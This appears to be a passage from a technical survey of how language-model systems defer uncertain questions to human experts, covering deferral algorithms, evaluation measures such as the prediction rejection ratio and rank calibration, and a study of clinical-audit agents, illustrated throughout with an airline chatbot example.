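The system learns only from the questions it defers, because nobody checks the answers it sends. The expert supplies the right answer to each deferred question, but only once it reaches the front of the queue.

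If the system decides when to defer based on the accuracy observed so far, a few lucky answers can make it stop deferring by mistake. Suppose the model is right 70 percent of the time at some level. There is a 34 percent chance that the first three reviewed answers are all correct. The observed accuracy is then 100 percent, so the system stops deferring at that level, receives no more reviews and never corrects the estimate. If the first three answers are wrong, the harm is much smaller, because the system keeps deferring and later reviews correct the estimate.

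KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, avoids the trap by being pessimistic. (The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler and "pessimistic Bellman deferral".) For each level, it uses the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the reviews. If n reviews have an observed accuracy of p, this is the smallest q, no higher than p, for which

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T

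where T is the total number of rounds. The expression in square brackets measures how surprising an observed accuracy of p would be if the true accuracy were q.

With T = 100,000, the right-hand side is about 14. After three correct answers out of three, the estimate is only 0.01. After 100 out of 100, it is 0.87, still below the threshold of 0.92 in the example with no queue. A level with a perfect record would need about 170 reviews to pass that threshold. The algorithm therefore defers a lot at first, but it explores less in this way when experts are busy because it always applies the queue-dependent rule.

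A recovering employee poses the same problem in reverse, because the system stops learning about her when it stops deferring to her. In both cases it makes sense to lean towards deferring, because deferring produces the data.

The tests used GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), NuminaMath (mathematics problems) and MedMCQA (medical multiple-choice questions). The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The table shows regret for Qwen3-4B over 100,000 questions, which is the extra penalty compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies from the start.

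| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less pessimistic version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Observed accuracy, without pessimism | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Agreement taken as accuracy, without learning | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Pessimistic, but ignoring the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

On MedMCQA, using the observed accuracy increased the loss by the equivalent of 2,237 wrong answers. Agreement among the model's answers was a poor guide to accuracy there. When all 20 answers matched, the model was right only 79 percent of the time, so a system that used agreement as its estimate of accuracy also did badly.

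On NuminaMath, agreement was a better guide, and simply trusting it worked better than KL-PBD. KL-PBD, the pessimistic algorithm, used many reviews to learn what the simpler method assumed. But the simpler method does not improve with more questions. When Saketos and colleagues doubled the number of questions to 200,000, its regret doubled, while KL-PBD's rose by less than a third. KL-PBD+, which requires less evidence at levels where experts have already reviewed a large share of the questions, had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

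Ignoring the queue was by far the most harmful mistake on two of the three datasets. On GSM8K it hardly mattered, because the model was right about 95 percent of the time and rarely needed an expert.

The reviews in these tests were stored correct answers. With real experts, KL-PBD would count every disagreement as an error by the model. Suppose the model and the expert are each right 90 percent of the time, make their mistakes independently and never give the same wrong answer. They would agree on 81 percent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9), so the system would estimate the model's accuracy at 81 percent. In the example where an error costs 10, it would then request reviews costing up to 1.9, although the model's actual error rate justifies only 1. An imperfect expert would therefore receive more questions than a perfect one. For free-form replies, the airline could avoid this by having a second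 person grade the chatbot's draft, but that would take time from the same staff.

### Asking about part of a case

Employees who are too busy to answer a whole question may still have time for the part that matters most. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) study how to choose that part in peer review, where researchers score papers submitted to a conference. The study divides a review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model scores all ten, and a human judges only a few. A statistical model then uses both sets of judgments to predict the average score that reviewers give the paper.

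Which aspects should the human judge? In the simplest version of the rule, the value of asking about one aspect is

(effect on the final score)² × (variance of the human's judgment that the AI's scores don't predict)

The value of asking people about one aspect of a reply depends on both how much that aspect affects the grade and how far the AI's scores are from people's judgment of it. Suppose an airline wants to predict how reviewers will grade a chatbot's reply. Tone has an effect of 0.8, but the AI's scores predict people's judgment of tone to within a standard deviation of 0.05, so the value of asking about it is 0.8² × 0.05² = 0.0016. The statement about deadlines has an effect of only 0.5, but the AI's scores miss people's judgment by 0.30, so the value of asking about it is 0.5² × 0.30² = 0.0225, about 14 times as much.

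If the AI always scores originality 0.2 too high, the statistical model can subtract 0.2, and no human needs to check the score. Sending people the aspects where they disagree most with the AI is a bad strategy, because the disagreement may be a constant bias that the model can correct.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10. Predictions based only on GPT-5-mini's scores for the ten aspects were off by about 0.70 points on average. The error was 0.481 using only human judgments on all ten aspects, and 0.475 using the AI's scores together with human judgments on three aspects. The errors for two other language models were within 0.013 points of the error with full human review.

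The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: claims and evidence, originality, and significance. A fixed list of those three did just as well, so adapting the choice to each paper had no benefit. The formula was still useful for finding the list. When two aspects were chosen, choosing by expected disagreement between human and AI gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the formula did, and choosing by effect on the score alone was often worse than choosing at random.

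Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgments from old reviews, so no reviewer took part in the experiment. The scores in those same reviews made up the average they were trying to predict, which makes prediction too easy. In a stricter test, they took the judgments from one reviewer and predicted the average score of the others. Human judgments on three aspects then gave 89 to 95 percent of the improvement from human judgments on all ten, compared with 94 to 98 percent in the easier test.

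The experiments also show how unreliable a single expert can be. One reviewer's judgments on all ten aspects predicted the average score with an error of 0.685 to 0.718, hardly better than GPT-5-mini's scores alone. Combining just two of the reviewer's judgments with the model's scores gave a lower error in every comparison. An organisation with only one expert per case may therefore do better to combine that person's judgments with the model's than to rely on either alone.

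The rule misses rare problems. Fewer than 4 percent of the reviews discussed ethics, so human judgments of ethics hardly varied, and the rule never selected it. Tan and colleagues recommend fixing a list of aspects that a human always checks, whatever the formula gives. In their tests, adding ethics took one more human judgment per paper and barely changed the accuracy.

A reviewer asked for three judgments instead of ten still has to read the paper, so her work falls by less than 70 percent. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved.

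## Measuring the model and the human together

An airline whose chatbot starts deferring questions to employees needs to know whether customers get better replies than before. Most published measures don't show this, because they cover only the replies the model sends, but they are still useful for comparing deferral signals. To illustrate them, suppose employees answered the same five questions as the chatbot, without seeing its replies, and reviewers graded both sets.

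| Question | Chatbot's confidence | Chatbot's grade | Employee's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Bereavement fare | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Seat change | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Refund | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Travelling with a pet | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.85 |

The chatbot averages 0.70 and the employees 0.85. The chatbot's confidence is a reasonable guide except on the bereavement fare, where its confidence is high but its answer is wrong.

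### Measures of the replies that the model sends

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers itself, and selective risk is the average loss on those answers. If the airline sends only replies with a confidence of at least 0.65, the chatbot answers three of the five questions, so coverage is 60 percent. Those three replies have an average grade of 0.70, so selective risk is 0.30. It would also be 0.30 if the chatbot answered all five, so deferring two questions hasn't improved the average grade of the replies it sends.

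Another threshold might give a different impression, so researchers usually try every threshold. They remove replies one at a time, starting with the least confident, and plot the average grade of the remaining replies after each removal. When replies are marked only right or wrong, this plot is called the accuracy-rejection curve.

| Share deferred | Average grade of the rest, ordered by confidence | Average grade of the rest, in perfect order |
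|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.825 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.875 |

The perfect order removes the worst reply first, which requires knowing the grades in advance. Random removal keeps the expected average at 0.70.

The area under the curve is its average height, here 0.745. (Some papers plot risk against coverage instead, in which case a smaller area is better.) The area depends heavily on the model's accuracy before any deferral. Zellinger and Thomson report an area of 0.96 for both DeepSeek R1 and o3, over deferral rates from 0 to 20 percent. The length of the reasoning was a useful signal only for DeepSeek R1, but o3 reached the same area because it was more accurate to begin with.

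The prediction rejection ratio removes this effect by comparing the signal with random and perfect ordering:

(signal's area − random area) / (perfect area − random area)

In the example, the ratio is (0.745 − 0.70) / (0.875 − 0.70), or about 0.26. A perfect signal scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a worse-than-random one scores below 0. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) used the ratio to assess how well different signals identify sentences that are hard to translate or transcribe. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) points out that the ratio can be used with continuous grades as well as right and wrong answers.

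However, papers calculate the ratio over different parts of the curve. *Why Don't You Know?* stops once 75 percent of the answers have been rejected, because rejecting everything would be impractical. *ReDAct* (2026) stops at 50 percent, so that heavy rejection can't inflate the quality of the remaining answers. In the example, the ratio is 0.26 over the whole curve, −0.13 up to 75 percent and 0.08 up to 50 percent. Ratios from different papers are comparable only if they cover the same range. An airline with enough staff to answer a fifth of all questions should look only at the curve up to 20 percent.

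### Comparing signals without a pass mark

AUROC, the measure used in most of the studies described so far, requires each answer to be counted as right or wrong, so the result can depend on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.5, only the bereavement reply is wrong, and the AUROC is 0.25, much worse than guessing. For the same chatbot with the same confidence, the AUROC is 0.67 with a pass mark of 0.7 and 0.83 with a pass mark of 0.85.

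Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, found the same problem with GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions graded by word overlap. A signal based on the probability of the whole answer looked worse than its rivals with a pass mark below 0.2 and better than all of them with one above 0.8. They propose a measure that needs no pass mark. A signal is rank-calibrated if replies with higher confidence have higher grades on average. To measure how far a signal is from this ideal:

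1. Sort the replies by confidence and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. For each group, find the share of the other groups that have at least as high a confidence, and the share that have at least as high an average grade.
3. Take the difference between the two shares, ignoring its sign, and average it over the groups.

Suppose each row of the first table is the average of 100 similar replies. For the bereavement group, one of the four other groups (0.25) has higher confidence, but all four (1.00) have higher grades, so its error is the difference, 0.75. The baggage group has an error of 0, and the other three have 0.25 each. The rank-calibration error is the average across the five groups, 0.30. Five groups in random order would have an average error of 0.40, so this signal is only a little better than chance.

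The method uses only the order of the scores, so it can compare a stated confidence between 0 and 1 with a semantic entropy that has no upper limit. But it ignores the size of a mistake, so two neighbouring groups in the wrong order add the same error whether their grades are 0.80 and 0.79 or 0.80 and 0.20. An airline would care much more about the second case, and the prediction rejection ratio does reflect the difference.

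Platt scaling can't reduce the rank-calibration error, because a rising curve leaves the order unchanged. Huang and colleagues instead recommend histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average grade of past replies in the same range. In the example, a confidence of 0.85 would become 0.2, and the bereavement questions would be the first to reach an employee. For GPT-3.5-turbo's answers on SQuAD, binning reduced the error of semantic entropy from 0.100 to 0.037. (The models in these experiments are old, and no human graded the answers.)

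*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these measures to 46 signals, using three older open models and four tasks. One task asked for long encyclopedic answers, which a judge model graded by how many of their claims had support and whether there were enough of them. The best signal depended mostly on the task. For a given model, the rankings of the signals on two different tasks had an average correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 for two different models on the same task. In one setting, the length of the answer beat all 46 signals. An airline should therefore compare signals on its own questions and include length among them.

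Agnimo and colleagues also tried a second judge model, which was more lenient towards the long answers. The two judges ranked the answers similarly, so the comparison of signals hardly changed. A lenient judge can still distort a measure that compares the chatbot's grades with an employee's.

### What happens to the deferred questions

*Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) describes rejected answers as ones the system doesn't use, and suggests that a person could handle those questions instead. However, the prediction rejection ratio would be the same whatever that person wrote, so relying on it can lead to the wrong choice of signal.

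Suppose an airline's model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an expert has time for 100 of the 1,000. The airline can use either signal A or signal B to choose which 100 go to the expert.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors among the 100 deferred questions | 60 | 40 |
| Kept answers that are right | 860 of 900 (95.6%) | 840 of 900 (93.3%) |
| Deferred questions that the expert gets right | 50 | 95 |
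| Right answers from the whole system | 910 | 935 |

Signal A catches more errors, and the answers the model keeps are more accurate, but the system gives 25 more right answers with signal B. This could happen if signal A picks out questions about itineraries with several airlines, which are hard for everybody, while signal B picks out questions about delayed flights, which an employee can answer by looking at the departures screen.

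The gain from deferring is the number of deferred questions that the expert gets right minus the number that the model would have got right. With signal A, the expert's 50 right answers replace 40 from the model, a gain of 10. With signal B, 95 replace 60, a gain of 35. If each consultation has a penalty of 0.10, as in the airline example, 100 consultations have a total penalty of 10, which cancels signal A's gain.

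An oracle expert, who is right on every deferred question, would hide all this. Signal A would give 960 right answers and signal B 940. If the expert were right on 90 percent, regardless of which questions were deferred, the totals would be 950 and 930. Signal A comes out ahead at any fixed success rate, because the two signals then differ only in how many errors they catch.

### A score for the whole system

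A system measure adds up the grades of everything customers receive and subtracts what the human's help costs:

value per question = (grades of kept replies + grades of the human's replies − cost of human time − cost of delay) / number of questions

Suppose the airline in the first table defers the two least confident replies, on refunds and pets. The grades of the three kept replies add up to 2.1, and the employees' replies to the other two questions add 1.55. The two consultations subtract 0.20. If there is no penalty for delay, the value is (2.1 + 1.55 − 0.20) / 5 = 0.69. This value is hard to interpret without baselines.

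| Policy | Value per question |
|---|---|
| Chatbot answers everything | 0.70 |
| Employees answer everything | 0.75 |
| Random deferral of two questions in five | 0.72 |
| Deferral of the two least confident replies | 0.69 |
| Perfect rule | 0.85 |

The airline would do better with no deferral than with this signal, even though the signal's prediction rejection ratio was positive. The signal keeps the chatbot's bad bereavement reply and defers the refund question, which the chatbot answers better than the employee.

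The most important baseline is random deferral at the same rate. Employees are better than the chatbot on average, so handing them any two questions will usually raise the average grade. Only a comparison with this baseline shows whether deferring on the signal works better than deferring at random. If the "employees only" baseline has the highest value, as it does here among the policies the airline could actually use, the airline has no reason to run the chatbot.

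The perfect rule defers the questions on the bereavement fare and the pet, where the employee's grade is higher even after the penalty. It shows how much room there is for improvement, but it relies on hindsight. If an employee and a chatbot were equally good and their grades varied only by luck, a rule that always picked the higher grade would still seem to gain something. Saketos and colleagues make a fairer comparison. Their ideal rule is based on how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, not on whether a particular answer is right.

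Delay can change how the policies rank. If each deferred customer waits three hours, and each hour lowers the value of the reply by 0.02, every deferral loses another 0.06. Having employees answer everything is then worth 0.69, slightly less than using the chatbot alone. In practice the gap would be larger, because the queue would grow if employees had to answer every question.

### READY

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a report from the company Scale AI, build the human's part into the evaluation. Their framework, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), starts from a target for the share of cases that the whole system must get right. It calculates

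reliability = coverage × accuracy on kept cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases

and picks the cheapest deferral policy that meets the target. If every review has the same price, this is the policy with the fewest reviews.

The test used clinical audits, in which an AI agent searched a patient's record to answer a question such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answered "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", and stated its confidence. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference verdict. Sixteen agents each handled the same 750 cases.

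Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. On the first half, the agent's reliability at that threshold had to exceed the target by five percentage points. The agent then qualified if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability reached the target on the second half. Over a range of targets, 95 percent of the policies qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46 percent without it.

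No clinician reviewed any of the deferred cases. The calculation assumes that reviewers get 90 percent of them right. The table shows some of the results for a target of 76 percent. The last column gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the chosen threshold would still qualify.

| Agent's model | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to reviewers | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 68% |
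| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 81% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 85% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 75% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 76% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | Did not qualify |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more reviews because its confidence predicts its errors less well (AUROC 0.601 versus 0.681). A higher AUROC doesn't always mean fewer reviews. Qwen-3.7-Plus has a higher AUROC than MiniMax-M3 and the same accuracy, yet it needs almost twice as many reviews. Many of Qwen's answers share the same stated confidence, so the threshold can move only in large steps, and the first threshold that met the target overshot it by a wide margin. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every answer to reviewers.

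GLM-5.2 failed for the opposite reason. It kept 89 percent of the cases. The system's estimated reliability was 76.2 percent, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5 percent. Even perfect reviewers couldn't have raised the lower bound to the target, because they would have seen too few cases.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers are right 90 percent of the time. With reviewers who are right 80 percent of the time, the average share of cases sent to them rises from 53 to 76 percent over the range of targets, and in 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target they have to review every case.

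Fixing the reviewers' accuracy at 90 percent also means the study can't show whether a clinician and an agent together would be more accurate than the clinician alone. The answers the agents kept were always less than 90 percent accurate, so reviewing every case gives the most reliable system, and the agent only saves reviews. The fixed figure also ignores that some cases are harder for clinicians than others, which is the weakness that misleads the airline in the choice between signals A and B. If the cases that Claude Sonnet 5 flags are unusually hard for clinicians, its advantage over GPT-5.4 will shrink. The last column is somewhat reassuring, because Claude Sonnet 5's threshold would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68 percent of the time.

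Chatrath and colleagues also tested a cruder policy that sends every "not enough data" and "medically ambiguous" verdict to reviewers and applies the confidence threshold only to the rest. It needed slightly fewer reviews on average (48.9 against 53.0 percent), although they had expected it to waste reviews. The agents were wrong on about half of those verdicts, so the type of answer was a useful signal. An airline should include a similarly simple rule in its baselines, such as deferring every question about refunds.

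Success in READY is binary. When success also required that the agent's investigation have no disqualifying flaw, the average share of reviews rose from 53 to 70 percent, so the definition of success can greatly affect staffing. The reliability formula would work equally well with average grades in place of the two accuracies, but the confidence bound would need a different calculation.

### How experiments represent the human

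The table compares the main deferral experiments. "Human time" indicates whether the reported results include the time people spent or a price for that time.

| Study | Task | Grading | Who received the deferred questions | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Customer chats on Taobao | Customer ratings and repeat contacts | Real workers | Counted, as speed of service |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Treatment of patients described in writing | Known diagnoses | Real clinicians | Not counted |
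| Strong and colleagues, pilot study | Reports on spinal scans | Known diagnoses | Real researchers who weren't specialists | Not counted |
| Korthals and colleagues | Grading students' programming answers | Human scores | Recorded human scores | Estimated |
| Sun and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Right or wrong | Recorded readings, pooled | Only the share deferred |
| Tan and colleagues | Predicting reviewers' scores for papers | Distance from the average score | Judgments taken from recorded reviews | Only the number of judgments |
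| Chatrath and colleagues | Clinical audits | Match with a reference verdict | Nobody; reviewers assumed 90 percent right | Fixed price per review |
| Zellinger and Thomson | Difficult mathematics | Right or wrong | Oracle expert | Not counted; answers assumed instant |
| Fanconi and van der Schaar | Multiple-choice science and medicine | Right or wrong | Oracle expert | Fixed price per question |
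| Saketos and colleagues | Mathematics and medical questions | Right or wrong | Oracle expert with a queue | Simulated price and waiting time |
| Gupta and colleagues | Translation and trivia | Quality scores and accuracy | Larger model | None involved |
| Soiffer and colleagues | Translation, summaries, reading and trivia | Automatic scores | Larger model | None involved |
| Rayan and Tewari | News summaries | Loss per token | Larger model | None involved |
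| Rajesh and colleagues | Epilepsy prescriptions | Match with the doctor's prescription | Nobody | Not counted |

The Taobao experiment is the only one in which real people took over free-text conversations and the results included the time they spent. Customers did the grading, and they can judge whether a reply was polite and quick but often can't tell whether it was correct.

Experiments that defer to a larger model instead of a person can test a deferral signal cheaply on thousands of questions, but the benefit of deferring may not carry over to people. Larger models tend to be better than small ones on every kind of question, whereas a person may be much better than the small model on one kind and worse on another.

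Simulating an oracle, an expert who is always right, gives an upper bound on the benefit of deferral. If deferral isn't worthwhile with an oracle, it won't be with a real expert. Oracle simulations are also a sensible way to study how the deferral rule should respond to a backlog in the expert's queue. They are a poor way to choose between deferral signals, because a signal scores well in them for finding questions that nobody can answer.

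Recorded answers include real human mistakes. If people have answered every question in the test set, researchers can calculate the system's value at any threshold, and that of all the baselines, without collecting more answers. But recorded answers leave out any effect of the handover itself, and usually the pressure of having 50 other customers waiting.

Only a live experiment includes those effects, and the airline has to assign questions or workers at random to separate them from everything else that changes. Live experiments are expensive, so the airline can compare only a few policies. They also show only the answer the customer received, so when an employee takes over a question, the airline still has to grade the chatbot's unsent draft to know whether deferring helped.

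The airline could reduce the cost by first using recorded answers to narrow down the choice. Two deferral rules give different results only on questions that one defers and the other keeps, so comparing signals A and B would require the expert to answer at most 200 of the 1,000 questions, plus a random sample of the others for the baselines. The test set can't be much smaller than 1,000 questions, however. If the two signals defer entirely different questions, and the expert's mistakes are independent of the model's, the difference of 25 right answers has a standard error of about 9. With 100 questions, the expected difference would be 2.5 right answers and the standard error about 3, so the airline could easily pick the worse signal.
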